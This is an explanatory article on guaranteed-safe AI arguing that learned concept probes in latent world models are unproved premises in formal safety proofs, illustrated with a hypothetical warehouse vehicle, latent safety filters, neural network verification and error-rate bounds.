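# Learned Concept Probes as Unverified Links in Guaranteed-Safety Arguments

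## World models, safety specifications and concept probes

A concept probe is a small classifier that reads a human concept, such as "a person is in the way", from the internal numbers of a larger machine-learning model. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what a model has learned. Some AI safety researchers also want to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay safe, and several of their designs run the proof inside a learned model of the world, whose internal numbers come without human labels. Something has to sort those numbers into safe and unsafe ones before anyone can prove that the system avoids unsafe situations. In many designs a probe does this, so the proof depends on the probe's output.

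### Guarantees relative to a model

Most evidence that an AI system is safe comes from tests in which engineers run the system in many situations and count the failures. Tests cover only the situations somebody tried. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI", which would add a proof to the tests. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which changes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a collision during one working day is below one in a million.

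The words "according to the world model" limit what such a proof establishes. An engineer can prove that a beam will carry a given load if the steel has a given strength. If the supplier delivers weaker steel, the beam may break even though the calculation is correct. Similarly, a proof about an AI system applies to the real world only as far as the world model and the specification match it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities and cites the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. It includes world models with formal guarantees among the programmes worth pursuing, but notes that they are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models themselves. An agent would refine a predictive model from experience while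 building a symbolic summary of it that a verifier could work on.

### Levels of world models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible world models by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and in the design of the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
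- Level 2: a learned generator of probabilistic causal models, that is, of models that state what causes what and how likely the effects are. Researchers can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that human scientists have written.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning that they simplify the physics without ruling out anything the physics allows.
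- Level 5: no particular world model, because the proof covers all possible worlds.

The learned world models that roboticists now use belong near the bottom of this scale, at about Level 1.

Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. Level 0 means there is no specification. A Level 7 specification captures everything that people might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write one. A Level 4 specification is a logical formula in which some of the parts are neural networks that connect human concepts to physical states. These networks are "uninterpreted", meaning that the formula uses their output without an explanation, in terms a person could check, of how they produce it.

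A specification of this kind uses logic for some parts and learning for others. Take the rule "the vehicle never touches a person". Logic has exact symbols for "never", and a verifier has exact rules for reasoning with them. Logic has no built-in symbol for "touches a person", so someone must supply a safety predicate, a condition that either holds or fails in each situation. In the simplest case, an engineer writes the predicate as a formula, such as "speed is above 2 metres per second". Dalrymple and colleagues remark that the logics used for specifications can also take neural predicates, where a trained network computes whether the condition holds. The logic allows this because a trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, though a very long one to write down.

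### A warehouse vehicle and its world model

In a hypothetical warehouse, a driverless vehicle carries pallets between shelves where people also work. It has one forward-facing colour camera (640 by 480 pixels) and chooses a steering and speed command ten times a second. The safety rule is that it must never touch a person. Its engineers have trained a world model on recordings of ordinary driving, but the model has no variable called "person".

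A world model, as Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, puts it, is an internal representation with which a system interprets its surroundings and anticipates how they may change. The vehicle's model has two learned parts. The encoder, E, takes an observation o, here one camera image, and compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state z:

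z = E(o)

An image from this camera has 921,600 numbers (640 × 480 pixels with three colour values each). The latent state might have a few hundred. It had 544 for one of the simulated robots in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025). The encoder in that paper also takes in the model's prediction of the current latent state, made one step earlier, so z can carry some memory of earlier images. The notation z = E(o) omits this prediction.

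The other part is the latent dynamics, f. It takes the current latent state and an action a, and predicts the next latent state:

z′ = f(z, a)

The output of f has the same form as its input, so the vehicle's computer can apply f repeatedly. From one image and a planned series of twenty commands, it can compute twenty predicted latent states covering the next two seconds, without having to generate any predicted images.

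The numbers in z have no names because E and f can be trained without including any human concept in the objective. In the simplest design, engineers take two successive images from a recording, together with the action between them. They encode both images, apply f to the earlier latent state, and adjust E and f to shrink the squared distance between the predicted and actual later latent states. This objective alone has a useless solution, since the prediction would always be perfect if E turned every image into the same list of numbers. Designers therefore either add a term that keeps the latent states spread out or require that another network can redraw the image from z. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added such a term for their simulated robot finger in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* They varied the mass, drag and stiffness of the objects the finger pushed, but the prediction objective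 included none of these properties, so they had to measure whether the latent state held them.

The same applies to people in the warehouse. A worker who steps into the aisle changes the image and what happens next, so there is some reason to expect training to encode the worker in z. But that information may be spread across many of the numbers and mixed with information about shadows and shelving. Nobody can point to the 37th number and label it "person". Zou makes the general point that world models often leave out safety constraints and the limits of acceptable behaviour because their designers built them for prediction.

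### Why pixels offer no formula for "person"

The safety rule is easy to write if the true state of the warehouse is known. Let x be that state, meaning the position and shape of every object and body. The predicate "touching a person" holds when the distance between the vehicle and the nearest human body is zero. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) expresses true safety as a function of the state, h(x), which is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the vehicle, h(x) could be the distance to the nearest person minus one centimetre.

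The vehicle receives only o, however, and the formula for x cannot be applied to it. One would need a rule that takes 921,600 colour values and returns "yes" exactly when they show a person. Such a rule is hard to write because people vary in size and clothing, crouch, carry boxes, and stand half hidden behind racks, and a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel even when the same people are there. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying camera-based systems with the help of simulators, states that any grid of colour values counts as an image, but very few such grids make sense, and no one can describe which. To state that a car avoids all pedestrians, one has to know whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are, "which we do not know formally from just the image".

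The perception gap is the lack of a formal definition linking raw sensor data to the human concepts in a safety specification. An engineer writing a person detector by hand would need the same missing definition, so the gap is not specific to neural networks. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write down the image processing by which they recognise their own mother.

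Partial rules for recognizing pedestrians do exist. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of how the car industry's software safety standard applies to machine learning, describes several uses for them. Some rules give necessary conditions for being a pedestrian, and others give sufficient conditions. A third kind identifies changes that must not affect the classification, such as adding snow to a picture of a pedestrian. In one arrangement, a hand-written program applies the partial rules first and passes every image it cannot decide to a trained classifier, which is still the only definition of a pedestrian available for those images.

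A simulator offers another way to get a definition. A programmer places the people in a simulated warehouse, so the program has an exact record of where each one stands. *CAMUS* builds on this by treating the settings that put a pedestrian into a simulated scene as a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A verifier can then check whether a network avoids every pedestrian that fits the specification. The definition is exact, but it covers pedestrians as the simulator draws them, not the real people the warehouse camera films.

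### Probes

People can tell whether a picture shows a person even if they cannot define "person" in pixels, so engineers can build a probe from human judgments. They have people label images, then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the latent states. Here the concept is "unsafe", so the probe is a function l that maps a latent state z to "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers also call this kind of probe a failure classifier.

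Nakamura and colleagues trained one for their latent safety filter, a system that overrides a robot's action when the world model predicts a failure that will soon be unavoidable. One of their robots had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, and a spill is about as hard to define in pixels as a person. Their method starts from two sets of observations, one safe and one unsafe. The encoder turns each observation into a latent state z, and the classifier gives z a score, m(z). A negative score means "unsafe". Training then lowers a penalty, which for each example is

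- max(0, δ − m(z)) if the label is "safe", and
- max(0, δ + m(z)) if the label is "unsafe",

averaged over each set, with δ a small positive number. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the classifier gives some latent state a score of 0.3. If the label is "safe", the penalty is zero. If the label is "unsafe", it is 0.4, and training pushes the score down. The number δ is there to block a degenerate solution: without it, a classifier that gave every latent state a score of exactly zero would pay no penalty at all.

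Such classifiers can be tiny. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues used a network with two layers and 16 hidden units. Their labels were free because the simulator recorded the true positions of the car and the obstacle. The warehouse engineers have no such record, so they must pay people to label images. They also can't safely stage collisions with people, so their examples of contact must come from dummies or simulation.

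Researchers already used probes routinely to study world models. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) follows a common pattern. It trains probes on 50,000 latent states from each simulated environment and tests them on 5,000. It uses a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and a small neural network for comparison. A good score for the linear probe indicates that the latent state encodes the quantity in a simple form. If only the network does well, the encoding is more complex. A linear probe on one of the vision-only world models that Tan and colleagues trained accounted for 99% of the variation in an object's position on test data. They had frozen the world model, so training the probe did not change the latent state. Engineers train both these research probes and safety probes on labelled latent states, although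 the research probes return quantities such as a position and a safety probe returns a verdict.

As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes, engineers can use safety labels to train a probe on top of a frozen world model, or add the labels to the world model's own training so that safety partly shapes the latent state. They can also train a separate encoder on the labels alone and run it beside the unchanged world model. The warehouse engineers choose the frozen model because they have many hours of unlabelled driving but few labelled images, and because they can replace the probe later without retraining everything else.

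An ordinary person detector that works on camera images would also answer the question "is there a person?", and engineers have plenty of those to choose from. For a proof about the future the probe has an advantage over them. A detector needs an image, and there is no image of what has not happened yet. The latent dynamics do supply predicted latent states, and the probe can judge these as readily as current ones: l(f(z, a)) is its verdict on where action a would lead. The verifier can therefore take up the rule "never touch a person" in a form that refers only to E, f and l. It picks a set of starting latent states, say all those that the encoder produces when the aisle ahead is clear, and lets the vehicle's control program choose the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. With z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁) and so forth, it then tries to prove that

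l(z₁), l(z₂), …, l(z₂₀) are all "safe"

for every starting state z₀ in the set. The warehouse's owner wanted something else, namely that h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(x₂₀) are all zero or above, where the x's are the true states of the warehouse over the same two seconds.

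## How trained predicates enter formal safety proofs

A neural network verifier needs both a network and a property to prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes this property as usually consisting of a precondition on the network's input and a postcondition on its output. The verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition, or to find a counterexample. "Never touch a person" does not fit this form, because nobody can write "person" as a condition on pixels. Researchers have worked around this by having a trained network supply the missing condition.

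### A second network inside the property

The plainest version comes from Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. In their example, a network c drives a car. It takes an image o from the front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The car must slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Stop signs have no definition in pixels either, so they propose training a second network, g, which takes the same image and answers "yes" if it detects a stop sign. They call g a specification network. The rule becomes

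if g(o) = "yes", then c(o) = "decelerate", for every image o.

To check the rule, the verifier turns both networks into equations. Each neuron gets a variable, and an equation relates that variable to the neurons feeding into it. The verifier then adds the negation of the rule (g outputs "yes" and c does not decelerate) and searches for values that satisfy the equations and this added condition. Any solution contains an image on which c breaks the rule. If there is no solution, the rule holds for all possible images, including ones no camera has ever taken. The search handles g and c the same way because both are sets of equations.

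Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on small networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs. One property was "if g detects this class, the main network outputs this class". The prototype proved it for every traffic-sign network but for none of the digit networks. The researchers attributed the traffic-sign result to the low resolution of the images (16 by 16 pixels). Another experiment aimed to avoid counterexamples that look like random noise, which are of little use to an engineer. Its specification network was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly for unfamiliar images. When the property covered only images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like real digits.

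A proof of the stop-sign rule shows that c brakes whenever g outputs "yes". If g misses a sign behind a branch, the "if" part is false, so the rule counts as satisfied even if c accelerates. If g always output "no", the rule would be provable for any driving network.

Much therefore depends on where g comes from, and Xie and colleagues suggest three possible sources. Engineers could train g themselves, using different data from c's and preferably a different architecture, because the verifier can't expose a sign that both networks miss. Researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, as they already share datasets. A regulator or an inspection body such as Germany's TÜV could also issue reference networks. An official network would probably be better tested than a home-made one, and it would be clear who is responsible for it, but it would still be a trained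 network with an unknown set of misses.

### Concepts taken from captions

Training a specification network for a concept requires labelled images for that concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and training pushes the embeddings of an image and its caption to point in the same direction. The direction for "metallic" is the average of the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and that direction.

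Their predicates compare two strengths. "Wheels > ears" is true of an image if the image's embedding lies closer to "wheels" than to "ears". A typical rule for an image classifier is

if the classifier predicts "truck", then wheels > ears,

which checks whether the classifier has chosen "truck" for a sensible reason. The classifier they tested had an encoder of its own, so they also fitted a map from its embedding w to CLIP's embedding, of the form Mw + d, where M is a table of weights and d a list of offsets.

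The proof never touches pixels. Its unknowns are the 512 numbers in w, and the solver looks for values that meet these conditions:

- w lies in a box. In the simplest version, each side of the box runs from the smallest to the largest value that the number takes over the images classified as trucks.
- The classifier's last layer gives "truck" the highest score.
- Mw + d is closer in direction to "ears" than to "wheels".

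The last condition contains cosines, which are not linear, but the same length appears in the denominator on both sides and cancels. This leaves a linear program, which standard solvers handle well, and each one took at most a few seconds to solve. If the solver finds no solution, the rule holds at every point of the box.

Mangal and colleagues found that their rules held only in small regions. A single box around all the truck images contained many points that violated the rules. When they divided the class into smaller boxes, the violations shrank. They vanished in a few boxes, but each of those had been drawn around a single valid input and so contained only one point.

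They also state that their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that CLIP gives to the predicates. To check statistically whether CLIP's "wheels" is what people mean by wheels, they counted how often the expected comparisons held on test images. For trucks the rates were high, except in comparisons involving the concept "text". The map between the two embeddings adds further error, since it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test data. In one example, CLIP correctly labelled a picture as a plane, but the mapped embedding was labelled "ship". A later paper, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), keeps the concept predicates but replaces formal verification with statistical analysis.

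### Looking ahead in latent space

The rules so far concern one image at a time. The warehouse vehicle also has to look ahead, because it can be two metres from a worker, touching nobody, and already going too fast to stop. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues deals with such cases. It starts from the failure classifier's score m(z), which is negative when the latent state z looks like a failure that has already happened. (The penalty used to train this score, given earlier, is known as a hinge loss.) A method from control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, extends the score to a value V(z) that takes the future into account:

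V(z) = min{ m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. V(z) is the lowest score the vehicle will ever receive if it always takes the best available action. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the world model.

Suppose the vehicle is rolling towards a worker and m(z) is 0.6. Braking leads to a state with value 0.2, and driving on leads to one with value −0.4. The better of these is 0.2, so V(z) = min{0.6, 0.2} = 0.2, and the vehicle is safe if it brakes. At a higher speed, even braking might lead to a state with value −0.1. Then V(z) = −0.1, although the classifier's output m(z) is still 0.6. The filter allows a planned action a if V(f(z, a)) is above a threshold. Otherwise, it replaces the action with its safety policy's best action.

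If the world model, the classifier and the solution for V were all exact, the sign of V would show from which states failure is unavoidable. Classical reachability comes close to this in simple systems. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that reachability's guarantees assume known dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. A latent safety filter learns both, and an error in the world model can cause errors in the value function.

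The value function is itself another learned approximation. For systems with a few variables, engineers solve the equation on a grid of states. A latent state of 544 numbers rules this out, since a grid with only ten values per number would have 10⁵⁴⁴ points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate V by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, inside the world model's predictions. They also change the equation to

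V(z) = (1 − γ) m(z) + γ min{ m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

with γ between 0 and 1. The change ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it pulls V towards the present score. With γ = 0.9, a present score of 0.6 and a best next value of −0.05, V comes out at 0.06 − 0.045 = 0.015. That is slightly positive for a state that the original equation counts as doomed. In practice the threshold is above zero (0.3 on their robot arm) to allow for numerical errors and delays, and this would catch such a case.

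Other work with these filters shows that their training is approximate. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports results from the best saved version of each model because the training had minor instabilities. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a failure by showing the robot a picture of it. They calibrate a threshold for how similar a latent state may be to the picture, then apply the same threshold to V, assuming that the errors in V are marginal.

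### How well the filter worked

Nakamura and colleagues could measure these errors in one case, a simulated car that must steer around a round obstacle. The car's true state is three numbers (two for position and one for heading), so they computed the exact set of doomed states on a grid and compared it with the sign of the learned V. For reference, they trained a second value function by the same method, with access to the true state.

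| Share of all states | V from camera images | V from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged safe | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Unsafe, judged safe | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Safe, judged unsafe | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The F1 score combines the share of states judged safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises. It weighs both kinds of error equally, which makes it a poor summary for safety. The value function trained on the true state has the better F1 score, yet it wrongly passes almost four times as many unsafe states as the other value function. The 0.984 measures the combined performance of the classifier, the world model and the reinforcement learning that produced the value function, not the accuracy of the failure classifier alone.

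They then started the car from 250 states in which an exact controller can guarantee safety. Under the learned safety policy, the car avoided the obstacle from 240 of them and hit it from the other ten.

The other main result comes from the real robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. The researchers deliberately gave it a bad task policy, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter clearly helped, although 15 runs per condition is a small sample and a spill in about a quarter of runs is far from what people usually mean by a guarantee.

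Nakamura and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee. They write that even a perfectly solved value function V would offer an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. Their practical version "currently lacks formal assurances" because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors. Two of their experiments show the dependence on data. When they trained the simulated car's world model on drives without right turns, the filter erred on the cautious side and wrongly classed as unsafe some states from which a right turn would have saved the car. When they gave the robot arm stiffer bags of a different sweet, the filter failed to prevent spills, and they suspect that the world model could not predict how the new bags would move.

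### What a verifier can prove about the probe

No one has formally verified this whole chain of encoder, world model, classifier and value function. The probe is by far its smallest part, and here a verifier can do a complete job. Take a linear probe on a latent state that has only two numbers, p and q, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5:

m(p, q) = 2p − q + 0.5

At the point (1, 0.5) the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which means "safe". In the box of half-width 0.2 around this point, p runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and q from 0.3 to 0.7. The score rises with p and falls with q, so it is lowest at the corner (0.8, 0.7), where it equals 1.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.4. This is positive, so the probe classifies every point in the box as "safe". A quicker way to find this minimum is to multiply the half-width by the sum of the weights' absolute values and subtract the result from the score at the centre,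 which gives 2.0 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. By the same formula, the verdict holds for any half-width up to two thirds.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka et al., 2026) proves this corner rule for a linear classifier with any number of inputs. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it is easy to do for a latent state of 544 numbers.

A probe with hidden layers needs a more complex method. One option is to compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the box. The ranges may be wider than necessary, so this method sometimes fails to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, includes a small checker for such bounds. Another option is an exact search with a tool such as Marabou. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*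 (2025) used Marabou on networks with one layer of ten neurons, and it always reached an answer. The failure classifier for the simulated car is not much bigger, with 16 hidden units.

In the warehouse, such a proof can show that an error in the world model will not change the probe's verdict. Suppose the world model predicts that braking will lead to the latent state (1, 0.5), and the engineers know that each predicted number is off by at most 0.2. The latent state that the encoder produces a moment later must then lie inside the box, where the probe always reports "safe". *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes a related theorem by Lutkus and colleagues, which shows that a latent safety certificate carries over to the true system if it keeps a distance from the unsafe set proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. Computing that distance requires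 the true state.

The proof establishes that the probe's output is the same everywhere in the box. Cordeiro and colleagues class this kind of property as geometric because it does not depend on what the data mean. The proof does not establish whether the output "safe" is true, since the calculation uses only two weights, an offset and the box. The lowest score is 1.4 whether the latent states in the box come from images of an empty aisle or of a worker crouching behind a pallet.

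If the people who labelled the training images had mixed up the two labels, the same training could have produced the same probe with its signs reversed, −2p + q − 0.5. Its score is at most −1.4 in the box, so a verifier would prove "unsafe" throughout. Both proofs are correct, even though their verdicts contradict each other. A wider region of stability doesn't make a probe more trustworthy either. A probe with both weights at zero and an offset of 2 outputs "safe" for every latent state, and a verifier could prove its stability everywhere.

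The property can concern truth only if it includes some region where people already know the right answer. The most common choice is a small neighbourhood around each labelled example. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this "data as specification" and found the neighbourhoods too small to be of much use. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the regions a verifier could certify around the training images contained none of the test images. They covered far more test images by describing each class through the neurons its images typically switch on or off. Their best pattern covered 84% of the test images of its digit, and they proved that the network assigns that digit to every input with the pattern. The correct class is still defined by the training labels, which they note can also be wrong.

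Kezins and colleagues tried larger regions, using classifiers that screen text for toxic content. They drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 texts known to be toxic, then used a verifier to check whether the classifier would flag every point in a box. All three classifiers failed, including one built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B that had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts themselves scored far below the threshold, so overly large boxes were not the only cause of the failures.

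If the classifiers had passed, the proof would have covered toxic content only as those 10,000 examples define it. Kinds of harm missing from the examples have no box. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. The check also begins at the classifier's last layer, so it does not verify how the rest of the network turned each text into numbers.

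## The argument that a probe is an unproved premise

A verifier can prove what a probe outputs, but not that the output is true. The argument that a guarantee resting on a probe is therefore conditional runs as follows:

1. The warehouse's owner wants a guarantee about the world: the vehicle never touches a person.
2. The proof concerns latent states: the probe labels every predicted latent state "safe".
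3. The proof yields the guarantee only if the probe is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" for a world state that is in fact unsafe.
4. The engineers fitted the probe to a finite number of labelled cases.
5. No proof shows that the probe is sound beyond those cases.
6. The guarantee therefore holds only if an empirical claim about the probe is true.

### The proved statement and the wanted statement

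| | Proved | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, for t = 1, …, 20 | l(zₜ) = "safe" | h(xₜ) ≥ 0 |
| Starting points | every z₀ in the chosen set of latent states | every state x₀ of the warehouse with a clear aisle ahead |
| Source of the next state | the latent dynamics f | the real vehicle, floor and people |

Two assumptions connect the columns. One is that the world model predicts correctly. Write E(x) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the warehouse is in state x. Correct prediction then means zₜ = E(xₜ). The other assumption is probe soundness:

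if l(E(x)) = "safe", then h(x) ≥ 0, for every reachable x,

where "reachable" covers the states that the vehicle can get into under its control program. Suppose that the predictions are perfect. The proof then gives l(E(xₜ)) = "safe" at each step, and soundness turns this into h(xₜ) ≥ 0. Without soundness, nothing follows about h, however good the predictions are.

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has the same limit, since the verifier's inputs are a control program and a world model, not the real world. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a planner may be unsafe even when it finds no violations in its model, if the model omits the relevant event. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, make a similar point about self-driving cars. Engineers can build a highly dependable guard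 to check each driving decision, but the guard checks it against a model built by learned perception, and nobody can guarantee that model's accuracy.

Could someone simply prove that the probe is sound? The condition involves four functions. A verifier can write out the encoder E, the probe l and the distance h. The remaining function is the camera, c, which turns a state of the warehouse into an image. With the camera included, the condition reads

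if l(E(c(x))) = "safe", then h(x) ≥ 0.

Nobody has a formula for c that covers real people, their clothes and the light in the aisle. In a simulator, c is the rendering program, so a proof of soundness is at least conceivable. The lack of such a proof is therefore due to real cameras and the perception gap, and doesn't show that a proof is logically impossible.

Training pushes the probe towards soundness only on labelled images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* says the training penalty gives the classifier its meaning, but the penalty has no term for unlabelled images.

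Mootz and colleagues include a numerical version of soundness in their definition of a safety certificate. Their certificate is a function φ that assigns a number to each latent state and must satisfy φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable x. If the vehicle has 40 centimetres to spare, φ may be 30 but not 50. So whenever φ is zero or above, h is too. Their main theorem, which extends safety from the latent states to the physical system, assumes a weaker form of this condition. They write that the condition "is not automatic" and that the designer has to enforce it.

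### False-safe errors and false alarms

A probe makes a false-safe error when it outputs "safe" although h(x) is negative, and a false alarm when it outputs "unsafe" although h(x) is zero or above. Soundness rules out only false-safe errors. A probe that output "unsafe" for every latent state would be sound, but no plan would pass, so the vehicle would never move.

False alarms thus make the system less useful without invalidating the guarantee, but a single reachable unsafe state that the probe labels safe does invalidate it. *When World Models Lie* ranks errors in the same order, noting that they can make a safety filter overly conservative or, "more dangerously", overconfident in unsafe regions.

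### The older dispute over program proofs

An engineer could object that this problem is not specific to probes, because every proof about a physical object rests on an unproved premise. Computer scientists had this argument in the 1980s about program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) described a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals had reflected off the rising moon. Nobody had proved the warning program correct, but Smith argued that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world, and this model did not allow for the moon.

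Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. In his example, a specification requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets it. Given 14, for instance, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out the number 1, the answers −1 and −14 still pass. He added that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world.

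The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but argued that a program running on a machine is a physical process, so a completely reliable guarantee of its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten researchers called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), and denied that the field had ever promised absolute certainty. Fetzer answered that two of its founders, Hoare and Dijkstra, had promised it in print. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

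The logician Jon Barwise made the most useful contribution for judging probes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A theorem about a mathematical model applies to the world if the model fits the world closely enough, and usually nobody can prove that it does. Barwise did not think this dooms applied mathematics, because people often have good evidence that a model fits. He thought the models of computers used in program proofs fit better than average, since people build computers and understand how they work.

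The objection is correct by Barwise's standard, but that does not make all unproved assumptions equally well supported. Engineers know why a logic gate behaves as its mathematical model predicts, whereas the evidence for a probe is mostly its accuracy on labelled examples. Nobody chose the probe's weights for a reason, so nobody can explain why it should classify a new image correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They call this argument "fully general" because every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that may be false, and they say a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. One co-author added in a later reply to critics that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict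 the temperature.

Both replies concern world models and help less with a probe. "This steel withstands 250 megapascals" is an explicit assumption that an inspector can test on a piece of the steel. "This probe is sound" is also explicit, but an inspector can't tell from the probe's weights which situations it would miss. For a probe to be sound, its "unsafe" region must contain every unsafe state, which is the condition nobody has proved.

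The objection does show that a guarantee with an unproved premise can still be useful. People who verify programs assume that the compiler works, and often that the encryption is unbreakable, and their proofs still remove many errors. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes from such cases that every assumption "needs to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification".

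### Adding the probe's error rate to the bound

Since guarantees can be probabilistic, an imperfect probe might only lower the number. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose that a control program provably meets its specification for n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The program then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

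(1 − ε)ⁿ.

They state this for errors of the world model, but it also applies to the probe. If the proof succeeds and the predictions are right, the probe outputs "safe" at every step, so the vehicle can touch a person only at a step where the probe makes a false-safe error. Let ε be the probability of such an error at each step.

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the assurance after 1,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The vehicle makes ten decisions a second, so 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Keeping the total risk over those 100 seconds to 0.1% requires an error rate of about one in a million per step.

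| False-safe errors per step | Steps | Driving time | (1 − ε)ⁿ | Union bound, 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 seconds | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,000 | 1 hour | 2.7% | no assurance |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 100 seconds | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 36,000 | 1 hour | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 1 in a million | 288,000 | 8 hours | 75.0% | 71.2% |

A guarantee that the chance of a collision in an eight-hour day is below one in a million would need an error rate of about 3.5 in a trillion per step.

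The last column uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. This bound requires only the error rate at each step and holds however the errors are related. The product formula gives nearly the same result when the total risk is small, but it also requires the chance of an error at the next step, given no errors so far, to be at most ε. Independent errors meet this condition.

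Errors at different steps may not be independent. Suppose that the vehicle drives laps of ten steps and that a reflection blinds its camera at exactly one step per lap, chosen at random, causing an error. The error rate at each step is 10%. The product formula, which assumes independence, puts the chance of an error-free lap at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but the true chance is zero. The union bound gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, which is correct.

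In practice, errors probably come in runs, because a probe that misses a crouching worker in one image will tend to miss the same worker in the next. If every run lasts 50 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of 0.002 runs per 1,000 steps. The chance of any error in those steps is then about 0.2%, far below the union bound of 10%. But each run lasts five seconds, long enough for the vehicle to reach the worker.

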